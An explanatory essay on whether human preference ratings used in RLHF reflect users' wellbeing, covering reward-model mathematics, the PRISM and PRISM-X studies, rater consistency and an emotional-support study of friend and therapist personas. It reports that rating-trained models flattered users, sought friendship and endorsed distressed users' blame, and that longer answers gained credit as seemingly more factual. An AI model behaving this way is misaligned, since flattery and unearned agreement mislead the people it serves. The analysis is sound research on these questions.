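# Do annotator ratings capture the wellbeing of people who use AI?

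## How ratings of AI answers are collected and used in training

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that have learned from trillions of words of text to continue a piece of writing. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls a model at this stage a "document generator". The model also reproduces the biases in its training text. Developers turn it into a conversational assistant in a second stage, post-training, and they have relied on ratings for much of that stage. People read two or more answers to the same message and mark the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

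People ask AI assistants for code and recipes, but also about grief, illness, marriages and jobs. A rating records which answer someone liked when they read it. It doesn't measure whether that answer is good for the person who asked and has to live with it.

### From one rating to a trained assistant

Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant that her sister has humiliated her at a family dinner again, and asks whether to break off contact. The assistant drafts two answers. Answer A tells her that she has put up with enough and has every right to cut ties. Answer B also sympathises, but asks what happened after earlier quarrels and suggests that she wait a week before sending anything. A paid worker who knows neither sister reads the message and both answers and picks one.

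Workers who rate AI answers are usually called annotators. A lay rater is an annotator without professional training in the subject being discussed, such as family therapy. Annotators are often given a broad instruction, such as to choose the better or more helpful answer. An overall judgment like this, which is not about any particular behaviour or effect, is called a generic rating.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method in three steps. The developer first teaches the language model to follow instructions, then collects comparisons of answers and trains a reward model on them, and finally trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model is a second model that takes in a message and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much people will like the answer. Anthropic calls it a preference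 model. When several annotators have rated the same answer, the developer also has to combine their ratings, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists as a separate step.

The link between comparisons and scores is usually a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers to the same message. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

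P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. The gap equals the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that an annotator prefers answer A. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. If 90 do, it is ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. If they split evenly, the gap is zero, and training does not push the AI toward either answer.

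Training produces such scores by making many small adjustments to the reward model that reduce a penalty. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the answer the annotator chose. When the two answers have equal scores, the penalty is ln 2, about 0.69, whichever answer was chosen. If annotators chose A 70 times and B 30 times, the average penalty falls as A's score rises above B's, reaching a minimum of about 0.61 when the gap is 0.85. Widening the gap further raises the average penalty, because the 30 picks for B add more than the 70 picks for A remove.

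The gap of 0.85 measures how consistently people pick one answer over the other, not how much the choice matters. It would be the same if 70 of 100 annotators preferred answer A to answer B or if 70 of 100 preferred one birthday poem to another because it scans better. An even split is also ambiguous. It can mean that nobody saw a difference, or that half the annotators thought A reckless while the other half thought B cold. Some rating forms do record how strongly annotators prefer an answer. Anthropic's early research, for example, used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. But according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, almost everyone reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the formula.

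In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. At the optimum, the assistant's odds of producing A over B are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two answers' reward scores. Suppose the starting model produced the two equally often. With β = 1, the assistant's answers would reproduce the annotators' 70/30 split. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is (0.7/0.3) to the tenth power, roughly 4,800, and answers like B almost disappear. Real training does not reach this optimum exactly, but it can turn a preference that three in ten annotators did not share into nearly uniform behaviour for every user who sends a similar message.

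Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* extends nearly all of its analysis to DPO, since the method depends on the same human judgments.

Treating r as the worth of an answer, rather than just using the formula to fit data, requires a further assumption about the people who choose. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace this assumption to rational choice theory, in which a person picks whatever has the highest expected utility. Machine learning researchers use a noisy version of this, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. For two options, that is the Bradley-Terry formula again. Disagreement is then treated as random error around a true value.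 However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people depart from the ideal in systematic ways, including framing effects, anchoring and loss aversion. Random errors tend to cancel over many ratings, but a bias that most annotators share enters the score as if it were a preference.

RLHF relies on a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions. Lambert also argues that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, have many dimensions, and can be circular in complicated cases. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to a third answer C, the two score gaps add up to 1.69, and the formula predicts that 84% will prefer A to C. If most annotators in fact prefer C to A,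 their preferences are circular and no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

### Who does the rating

Paid annotators work under contract. According to Lambert, a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000 and covers several batches, and the buyer discards much of the early batches while the two sides work out what they want. Annotators follow detailed guidelines that the buyer and vendor agree on. These guidelines are usually private, but in 2022 OpenAI released those for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which explain how to rank answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. An annotator's choice therefore reflects both personal judgment and the guidelines, and the data do not show how much each contributed.

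Such an annotator has advantages. A careful one can check a factual claim, read both answers in full, apply one standard across hundreds of cases, and judge the sisters' quarrel without being angry about it. But the annotator bears none of the consequences and has only the text to go on. The message may not mention that the sister is ill, or that she looks after the woman's children three days a week.

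Users also compare answers to their own prompts. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers side by side and asks which is better, and the public site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) lets visitors compare models and declare a tie. In these comparisons, the woman herself chooses between A and B. She knows about the illness, the childcare and whatever else she left out of her message. But she has only her own side of the quarrel, and she doesn't know how either course will turn out because she has tried neither. On a public comparison site, the quarrel may not be real, since visitors can make up problems to see how the models handle them.

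When a user picks between two answers, the developer receives her choice but not the knowledge behind it. If she prefers answer A because she has already waited a month, and she has told nobody, the reward model still receives only her message and the two answers. Training can then attribute her choice only to features of the text, such as firmness or warmth, and the next person to receive a firm answer may not have waited at all.

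The thumbs up or down beneath an answer carries even less information, because it is a single bit about one answer, with no alternative for comparison. Some methods can still train on such signals directly. A thumbs up on answer A might mean that the woman felt understood, that she found the layout clear, or that she had already decided and was glad of the support. The ratings come only from users who choose to press the button. Thumbs are in one respect the most natural of these signals, since they come from people using the product for their own purposes, sometimes at the end of a long exchange. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, states that chats may enter the training data when users send feedback through the thumbs buttons.

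Researchers have not settled whether ratings from one of these groups hold for another. Lambert's textbook lists among the open questions whether labels that people make at work transfer to end users, and whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. Lambert also discusses whether the person who wrote a prompt should rate the answers. That person would have more context but would still lack hindsight. Paid annotators, users who compare answers and users who click a thumbs up or down nearly all rate an answer within minutes of reading it, before its effects on the user's life are known. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, note that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, so a model trained on them may fail to serve users' long-term interests.

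### What a person wants, and what is good for her

"What the woman wants" can refer to several things, and they need not agree.

If someone asks her what she generally expects from an AI assistant, she may say that it should be honest and tell her when she is wrong. That is a stated preference. If she sees the two answers on the evening of the dinner, she may choose A. That is a revealed preference, one that a person shows by rating concrete answers or choosing among them. The term comes from economics, where it covers what people show by choosing, but usage varies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class direct comparisons between options as stated preferences, presumably because someone who marks an answer as better is only saying that it is. Counting her click as a choice separates it from her general remarks about honesty, and that contrast matters most for ratings.

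Her considered preference is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and consequences and had reflected on them. Those might include an apology she has not yet read, or what a year of silence would be like. Researchers can't observe a considered preference directly. They can give people more information or more time, or ask them afterwards whether they regret what they did, but each of these is an imperfect substitute.

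A person's wellbeing is how well their life goes for them. Theories differ on what this consists in, and one family of theories says it is getting what one wants. It is still useful to distinguish wellbeing from considered preference, because people can knowingly want things that make their lives worse. A woman might decide, calmly and with full information, to stay in touch with a sister who makes her miserable, for the sake of their mother.

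Sharma and colleagues also distinguish values, which they define as "deeper guiding principles that transcend particular situations", from shallow preferences, which operate only in specific instances. In their view, each person has to discover her own values, and an assistant that substitutes its value judgments for hers risks disempowering her, even when the intention is good. If so, the fact that someone chose A on impulse does not by itself show that the assistant should have steered her to B.

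The sister's case is also a morally significant interaction, meaning an exchange whose answer affects a person's important interests or how they treat others. The answer here does both, and it could help or harm the sister, who takes no part in the conversation or the rating. A request to convert cups to grams is not morally significant. For such requests, what the user picks, what she would pick on reflection and what is good for her will rarely differ, so a generic rating is probably good enough.

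### How much human ratings count in 2026

Human ratings are no longer the only signal in post-training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from two alternatives. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model compares the answers, sometimes according to written principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known case. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, which works for mathematics, code and other tasks with clear rules.

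No program can check the advice about the sister. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference comparisons and rubrics (lists of criteria that a good answer should meet) as the two dominant forms of supervision in areas without verifiable rewards. So automatic checking has probably displaced preference data least in conversations where a user's wellbeing is at stake.

Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they still use human judgments. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that post-training aims at the values in a written constitution, and that paid crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Its summary for Claude Opus 5 lists both preference data used during reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which other models generated. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section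 3111* lists information from users and human trainers, as well as synthetic data.

None of these documents gives a proportion. Sharma and colleagues (two of the four were at Anthropic) wrote in January 2026 that post-training had evolved well beyond human feedback alone, but that such feedback "continues to play a central role". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* goes further, stating that most providers depend heavily on RLHF, though it concedes that there is little transparency about the process. Lambert writes in the textbook that the exact balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown, but that AI feedback has not fully replaced human data. The public record supports little more than the conclusion that human feedback is central, in an unknown amount.

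Human ratings have more influence than a count of them would suggest, because the model that gives AI feedback has usually been trained on human ratings itself. The methods also build on one another. *JudgmentBench* cites work that uses rubrics to generate artificial preference data, and other work that uses preference data to learn how to write rubrics. Outsiders can learn less from a written specification than it may seem, because they cannot trace how it shapes the ratings or how the ratings shape the model. Lambert describes that link as largely unaudited.

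### Evidence and target

Two questions run through any case in which ratings and some other standard disagree, and they need separate answers.

Ratings may not be good evidence of what people want. An annotator may guess wrongly about a stranger, and a user may click in anger. Even an accurate record of people's choices might not show what they want. Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that choice and preference are not the same thing. He also cites Albert Hirschman, who added in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may pick answer A while wishing they were the sort of person who would pick B.

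The other question is whether what people want is the right target. Even if ratings reported everyone's wishes perfectly, using them as the target would assume that preferences adequately represent human values and that an AI system should therefore be aligned with them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this assumption.

The remedies differ too. If annotators choose A but the woman would choose B after thinking it over, the measurement is at fault, and better-informed or later ratings could in principle fix it. If she would still choose A on reflection, and A leaves her lonelier, better ratings won't help, and the developer has to decide whether the assistant should serve her wish or her wellbeing.

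## The PRISM dataset: what people say they want and what they reward

The PRISM dataset contains both people's general statements about AI assistants and their ratings of specific answers. Researchers need both from the same person to find out whether people reward what they say they want, but most datasets contain only the ratings. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) built PRISM between 22 November and 22 December 2023 with 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They recruited them through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid research participants.

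Each participant began with a survey. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important it is that an AI model is factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on, and wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary assistant how to behave. Then they held about six conversations on subjects they chose. Some conversations could be about anything, some had to be about something that mattered to them, and some had to be about an issue that divides people in their community.

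Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message of each conversation. Participants scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number from participants so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The model with the highest score continued the conversation. At the end, participants rated how well the winning answer had done on the attributes from the survey, and how much each attribute had mattered to their choice.

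PRISM participants fall somewhere between the annotators and the users described in the previous section. They scored answers to their own messages, so they knew any context they had left out. But they were paid £9 an hour to take part, and someone who asked about a difficult relative may not have had a real one in mind. The sample also leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English.

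PRISM's ranking of models is now of historical interest only, because the models are old. They include GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, all instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer. The relation between what people say they want and what they reward is still relevant, because it depends on the person as well as the model, and developers still collect ratings of this kind. But the importance of particular features, such as length, may not carry over to settings where every answer runs to several paragraphs.

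### Stated priorities set against scores

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is the most detailed comparison so far of PRISM's survey with its scores. It covers 1,396 participants and the 29,347 answers they scored at the start of their conversations. Nearly all participants said that helpfulness, factuality and good writing matter, with average importance ratings of 89.6, 88.7 and 86.8 out of 100. Only agreement with their own values averaged near the middle of the scale, at 54.2.

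Since high marks for everything reveal little, Chen and colleagues worked with relative priorities: how far a person placed each of seven attributes above or below their own average, in standard deviations. They then compared answers to the same message from the same person, which removes differences between generous and strict raters. There was plenty to explain, since the best and worst answers to a message typically lay 52 points apart. The heart of the analysis is a weight for each person i on each attribute k:

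weight = β_k + γ_k × S_ik

Here β_k is the average reward for the attribute across all participants, and S_ik is the priority that person i gave it in the survey. The quantity of interest is γ_k, which is positive if people reward what they say they value and zero if their statements have no bearing on their scores.

To estimate γ, one has to measure how factual or creative each answer is, and the result turns out to depend on how one does it. Chen and colleagues tried three ways:

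- A text proxy is a simple count meant to match the survey item. For factuality it was the number of figures and capitalised words per hundred words, for safety the number of cautionary phrases.
- A lens composite is a weighted mix of twelve such text features, with weights chosen to predict how participants themselves perceived the attribute. The name comes from a theory in psychology on which people infer hidden qualities from visible cues.
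- An aggregate profile ignores the wording of the particular answer and uses the reputation of the model that wrote it, meaning how other participants rated that model on the attribute.

With all three in one analysis, the average γ was 0.00 for text proxies, 0.33 for lens composites and 0.85 for aggregate profiles. So people who care more than most about creativity give higher scores to the models that other people find creative, but not to answers with a more varied vocabulary, the text proxy for creativity.

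All seven reputations are closely correlated across the 21 models, so the match with profiles might arise simply because a profile picks out good models. Chen and colleagues checked this by pairing each priority with the profile of a different attribute, for instance a person's concern for safety with the models' reputation for creativity. The average γ fell to −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs when they analysed profiles alone. When they removed the general quality that the profiles share, γ was smaller but still clearly positive, at 0.29. The match is therefore real but small. At a γ of 0.85, ranking an attribute one standard deviation higher adds less than one point out of 100 to the score a person gives a model whose reputation for that attribute is one standard deviation better.

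The zero for text proxies is weaker evidence than it looks. Counting numerals is a poor way to detect factuality, and the count had almost no relation to how factual participants thought an answer was. A profile averages over many raters, which removes much of the noise. Part of the difference between 0.00 and 0.85 may therefore come from the quality of the measures rather than from participants' psychology. The result still counts against the simple claim that people have no idea what they like.

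### Length, lists and what people perceive

Length, which the survey had not asked about, was the feature most strongly tied to scores. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher, with topic, model and screen position held constant. Lists and headings raised scores by 1.93 points per standard deviation, relevance to the message raised them by 3.69, and refusal language ("as an AI, I cannot ...") lowered them by 2.14. Cautionary phrases made no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80.5 on average. All the features together, with model and position, explained about a quarter of the variation in scores within a conversation.

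Preferring longer answers is not necessarily a mistake. The answers were only about 57 words long, so an extra sentence may well be useful, and when participants commented in their own words, more of them asked at least once for longer answers (24%) than for shorter ones (7%). It is more troubling that participants perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. Someone who sincerely puts facts first and rewards the answer that seems most factual may actually be rewarding the longest one. PRISM has no independent check of the facts, so we can't tell from it how often this happened.

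A reward model predicts ratings from the text alone, so if longer answers seem more factual, a model in training can raise its predicted score by writing longer answers. The same could happen with answers to people in distress, because raters have to infer from the wording whether an answer would help.

Some statements did predict scores. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their comments gave length less weight in their other conversations, including later ones. Their priorities among the seven attributes did not predict how much weight they gave length. Asking people about a concrete property seems to predict scores better than asking about an abstract virtue. The reasons people gave for particular choices closely matched their perceptions of the winning answer but had little relation to its measurable features. Someone who says "I chose it because it was helpful" probably did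 find it helpful, but may not know what made it seem so.

Chen and colleagues tested whether information about a participant helps predict which of two answers that person would score higher in a conversation the analysis had not yet used. A simple model fitted to everyone's ratings together got 65.8% of pairs right. Adding personal information raised this by at most 0.13 percentage points. That gain came from people's comments on their other conversations, earlier or later, and, less certainly, from the models they had favoured in those conversations. The survey sliders brought no detectable improvement, and demographic details made the predictions worse. A more flexible model without personal information improved on the simple one by 1.11 points.

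The statistical analysis found stable differences in what participants rewarded, above all in the weight they gave to length. But six conversations are too few to estimate one person's weights. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02. The correlation was about as low in simulations where people did differ by the estimated amount, so the result is consistent with real differences. A developer with thousands of ratings from one user might estimate that user's weights much more accurately.

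### The same people two years later

In September 2025, 530 of the original participants returned for a second study. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, showed them the instructions they had written for an AI in 2023 and asked whether these still reflected their preferences. 92% agreed. Over the same period, the share who used such models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. This is a lenient test of stability, because people tend to stand by their own words when shown them. Just under half edited the text, but the edits were mostly small, and two years of experience with AI had not overturned what people said they wanted.

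Kirk and colleagues also used these people's ratings to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with direct preference optimization. They trained one version on everybody's PRISM ratings together. The other also learned a short code for each participant, so that it could adapt to that person. Participants then talked to both versions, the original model, and a model that had only a written description of the participant, without knowing which was which.

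Both trained versions scored higher than the original on a 100-point scale, the pooled version by 4.3 points and the personal version by 5.8. The difference of about 1.5 points between them agrees with the small gains that Chen and colleagues found by a different method. Most of the benefit came from learning what people in general reward.

Length was again part of what participants rewarded. Each additional 100 characters in a first answer multiplied the odds that a participant chose it by 1.57. An AI grader also scored the conversations on several traits from 1 to 10. It scored the trained versions higher than the others on specificity (by 0.46 points), sycophancy (0.50) and relationship-seeking (0.63), which is Kirk and colleagues' term for being inclined to act as a friend of the user. Even after the analysis allowed for length, participants' ratings rose by 4.9 points for each point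 of specificity, 2.3 for each point of sycophancy and 1.1 for each point of relationship-seeking.

Multiplying these figures suggests that specificity accounts for roughly 2.2 points of the trained models' advantage, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. People mostly rewarded answers that dealt with their actual situation, but their ordinary ratings also rewarded flattery to a lesser extent, though nobody had asked them to. The trait scores depend on how an AI grader classifies sycophancy. The grader gave similar results when Kirk and colleagues ran it again, but that shows only that it is consistent.

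PRISM-X gives reason for caution about ratings themselves. Participants scored and ranked the same four conversations minutes apart, and their highest score and first place went to the same model 68.8% of the time. Kirk and colleagues also compared these explicit judgments with behaviour, such as which model a participant turned to first or wrote to most. The two agreed in only 30% to 39% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four models.

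### Whether a rating records a preference at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, dispute the assumption, made so far in this comparison, that people have preferences and that scores reveal them, if imperfectly. They draw on research into opinion surveys, which has long faced the same problem. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many Americans gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They had no opinion, and answered because someone had asked. Survey researchers call such a response a non-attitude.

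Later work on decision-making described a less extreme case, the constructed preference, in which a person cares about the matter but forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, a patient may accept an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate but refuse the same operation when told it has a 10% death rate. Ghafouri and colleagues place people's responses on a scale by how much they reveal about a person's values. They applied the scale to 44 cases in PRISM where a participant gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same message.

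| Kind of response | What lies behind the score | Example from PRISM | Cases (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot, which shifts with what comes to mind | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
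| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that merely repeated the question scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, possibly not yet settled | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

They propose four tests for placing a response on this scale: whether the person gives the same item the same score at another time, whether the score stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, whether it stays the same when the options are reordered, and whether the person answers coherently across different items that involve the same value. None of these tests detects when annotators interpret the same word differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can be perfectly consistent while they measure different things.

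The 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but not how common they are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. The way they sorted the cases also isn't independent evidence that people lack preferences. They called a response a non-attitude largely when they could think of no reason to care about the answer, so all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, predictably ended up in that category. Some of the reversals may have happened because PRISM participants scored opening answers side by side, and a greeting that looks perfect beside three dull ones may look mediocre beside a better one.

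The paper's broader figure for PRISM is that the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items, about 20%. But only 65 of those pairs had identical answers. In the others, the message was the same but the answers differed, and raters are supposed to score different answers differently.

Non-attitudes are probably the lesser worry for the conversations that matter most here. None of the cases with subjective or value-laden content were non-attitudes, and most were constructed preferences. A rater who reads about the sister's insult at dinner has plenty to care about. She may prefer the answer that supports a break if she is thinking mostly about the humiliation, and the one that suggests waiting if, on another day, she is thinking about the years ahead.

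Random scores for greetings largely cancel out, but constructed preferences add up to a shared bias if the same wording pushes most people the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues found an example in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. Two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems differed, in the researchers' view, only in phrasing. One annotator scored them 100 and 0. The averages, which matter more for training, also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. Wording may not explain the whole gap, since a reader might reasonably think that a plan to "maximize reactor power output" sounds more like engineering than sabotage.

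### Does removing inconsistent raters remove noise or dissent?

The result from this work with the most direct consequence for training is that harm ratings depend on which annotators are counted. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half. According to the paper, removing the less consistent half reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests, and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points. The consistent annotators were stricter. If inconsistency is noise, ordinary averaging makes AI systems too permissive, and removing the noisy raters corrects this.

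The 13.2 points are the difference between the average of the consistent half and that of the inconsistent half. Because the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by only half that difference, or about 6.6 points.

The larger difficulty is the definition of consistency. PluriHarms annotators did not score the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected for the same number of requests picked at random from that annotator's work. A ratio well below 1 means the annotator scored requests on the same theme similarly, while a ratio near or above 1 counts as inconsistency.

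But requests on the same theme can differ a great deal. PluriHarms includes a question about which degrees senior executives at Goldman Sachs usually hold, and another about what personal details a named school records about its eighth-graders. Both could count as matters of privacy, but annotators gave them average scores of 6 and 51. A person who sees the difference gives more varied scores within the theme, and so looks less consistent than someone who treats every question about personal information as equally suspect. The measure may be distinguishing people who judge by category from people who judge case by case, and it would make sense for the first group to be stricter.

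Noise could produce the same pattern. Careless scores drift towards the middle of the scale, so a careless annotator will seem lenient on requests that most people consider very harmful. The overall averages cannot be used to distinguish carelessness from principled leniency, but the two should affect individual scores differently. Carelessness should lower scores for clearly harmful requests and raise them for clearly harmless ones, whereas principled leniency should appear mainly on contested requests, and should reappear if the same people were asked again.

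The reversal counts are also a reason for caution. In simulated panels of five annotators, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Some of these changes would occur with any half of the annotators, because one different vote can reverse a three-to-two split. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering makes a better reward model. Their tests can identify a rater who deserves a second look, but a developer who deletes the inconsistent half could be removing the people who noticed what was different about each case.

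### Reliable averages that change with the medium

Agreement among many raters can show that their ratings are reliable, meaning they come out the same when repeated, but not that they are valid, meaning they measure what they are supposed to. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) describes an experiment that distinguishes the two. It used 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two possible answers. One group of Americans read the answers and another heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. After exclusions, there were 94 raters, and each answer had around nine scores in each medium.

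Individual raters agreed poorly. The usual index of agreement, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than from the raters or chance. For a single rater it was 0.24 in text and 0.31 in audio. Averaging scores across raters improves reliability. By a standard formula, if a single rater has reliability r, the average of n raters has reliability nr / [1 + (n − 1)r]. With nine raters, 0.24 becomes 0.74 and 0.31 becomes about 0.80. Those figures are respectable, but many datasets have only one rater for each comparison.

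Broukhim and colleagues then found that readers and listeners preferred the same one of the two answers in 53 of 100 exchanges, where chance would give 50.

Near ties explain part of this. When two answers are about equally good, a second group of readers would often disagree with the first too, and agreement between the media was higher for pairs with a clear favourite. But the analysis also found that the medium shifted preferences by different amounts, and in different directions, from one exchange to another. In the 40 exchanges that made sense only in light of what had come before, the winner changed 68% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from pure noise. In the rest, it changed 35% of the time.

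The average rating from nine readers is fairly stable, and so is the average from nine listeners, but the two averages differ even though the words are identical, so they cannot both measure the answer's worth. Readers gave more credit for length and focused on detail in their comments, while listeners more often mentioned the user and whether the answer would help. Neither group had a better claim to be right. Establishing whether ratings are valid requires a standard outside them, which adding more raters does not provide.

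The outside readers' scores were on average within half a point of those that the original PRISM participants had given to answers to their own messages. This is limited evidence that annotators can substitute for users, because two groups can give similar average scores and still disagree about which answer is better. The researchers had also left out the conversations about values and controversies and removed anything distressing, and an outsider lacks little of what the asker knows when the question is a harmless one about physics.

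### Preference under the name of welfare

Kirk and colleagues measure something they call welfare in one of their analyses. They asked what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. They compared the results by the average score a population had given the chosen model, and by the share of conversations in which its opening answer had come first. On the second measure, the best model for the American sample reached 45%, so any single choice would leave most people with something other than their favourite. The analysis is useful for deciding whose ratings to collect, but it equates welfare with getting the answer one prefers. The paper warns that people's preferences can go against their own interests because they are short-sighted or lack information.

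PRISM cannot reveal such a conflict because it has no questions about participants' wellbeing. Participants did not report whether an answer made them feel better, whether they followed any advice, or whether they were later glad of it.

PRISM-X comes closer in subject matter, since one of its four conversations was about the participant's emotional wellbeing. People talked about their feelings or asked how to cope with stress, in conversations that could be as short as two minutes. Afterwards they recorded which model they preferred, how engaging and how personal each conversation had been, and what they would pay for a weekly subscription. The versions trained on ratings had the same advantage here as on other topics. They also flattered more and behaved more like a friend, and we can't tell from the participants' scores or subscription bids whether that did them any good. Clinically trained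 raters might have judged the same answers differently, but they too would have been judging the text rather than its effect on the participants.

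## Emotional support: lay raters compared with clinically trained raters

In *When Support Escalates Distress*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied AI answers to posts by people in distress. They revised the paper in September 2026 and retitled it *What Users Cannot See*. In the new version, both lay raters and clinically trained raters judge whether the answers agree with the person's account of what happened and who is to blame.

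### Comforting someone and agreeing with them

Suppose the woman whose sister humiliated her at dinner posts about it on an online forum: "My sister made fun of my job in front of everyone again. She does it on purpose. Nobody in this family has ever respected me."

An AI playing a close friend might reply, "Oh no, I'm so sorry. She does it because she can't stand to see you doing well. That's cruel, and the rest of them should be ashamed for sitting there."

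An AI playing a therapist might reply: "That sounds humiliating and lonely, with everyone watching. You don't have to decide anything about her tonight. People sometimes mock what they feel insecure about, so this may have had little to do with your job."

Chi and colleagues distinguish three behaviours in such answers.

| Behaviour | What counts towards it | Friend's answer | Therapist's answer |
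|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Acknowledging feelings, calming the person, affirming their worth | "I'm so sorry" | "That sounds humiliating"; "You don't have to decide anything about her tonight" |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining a general psychological pattern, contradicting the person's verdict on who is to blame | Nothing | "People sometimes mock what they feel insecure about" |
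| Endorse | Treating the person's guess about motives as fact, joining in the blame, raising the emotional temperature | "She can't stand to see you doing well"; "That's cruel" | Nothing |

Each behaviour has three features, and a judge scores each feature from 0 (absent) to 4. Chi and colleagues grouped the features using factor analysis, which finds scores that rise and fall together. Soothing and endorsing had a correlation of only 0.04, so warmer answers were hardly more likely to take sides. For example, an assistant can comfort the woman fully without telling her that her sister acted out of spite.

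The worry about endorsement comes partly from research on friendship. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose described co-rumination, in which friends dwell on a problem together and validate and intensify each other's feelings. Co-rumination is associated with poorer mental health, even though it seems supportive. Chi and colleagues suspect that AI answers can work in the same way.

However, endorsement is sometimes right. If the woman had written that her husband takes her wages and reads her messages, an answer that called this controlling would endorse her account and probably help her more than suggesting that he may be under stress. Judges following the scoring guide describe what an answer does and ignore whether it was the right thing to say, so a high endorsement score does not by itself mean a bad answer. This is one difference from sycophancy, which is excessive by definition. Experiments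 on personal conflicts test sycophancy more directly.

The categories also depend on what the writer has already said. If she blames her husband, "he was wrong to do that" counts as endorsement. If she blames herself, "this isn't your fault" counts as reframing, although the moral judgment is much the same. The score measures agreement with the writer, and her post may not include the facts needed to judge whether she deserves it.

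### How the friend and therapist roles change the answers

Chi and colleagues took 2,991 posts from Reddit forums where people either vent or ask for advice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answered each post three times: with no role, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two models from other companies, Qwen3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the answers, about 9,000 in all. In the first version of the study, GPT-5.3 graded its own answers, which might have hidden faults that the model doesn't detect. But the main results held when Qwen scored those answers.

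Answers in the friend role endorsed more and reframed less, while answers in the therapist role did the opposite.

In a separate check on 1,000 posts, the friend role raised the combined score for the three endorsement features by 0.52 points compared with GPT-5.6's answers without a role, and the therapist role lowered it by 0.16. The scale appears to run from 0 to 12, so these are modest shifts in the average answer. The shifts had been larger with GPT-5.3 and the original instructions, at 0.73 up and 0.42 down. The original friend instruction described someone "always on my side", which is almost a request for endorsement, while the new one says only that the model is a close friend of the writer. Both the model and the wording changed, so the check can't separate their effects, but the friend role increased endorsement even without an explicit request for loyalty.

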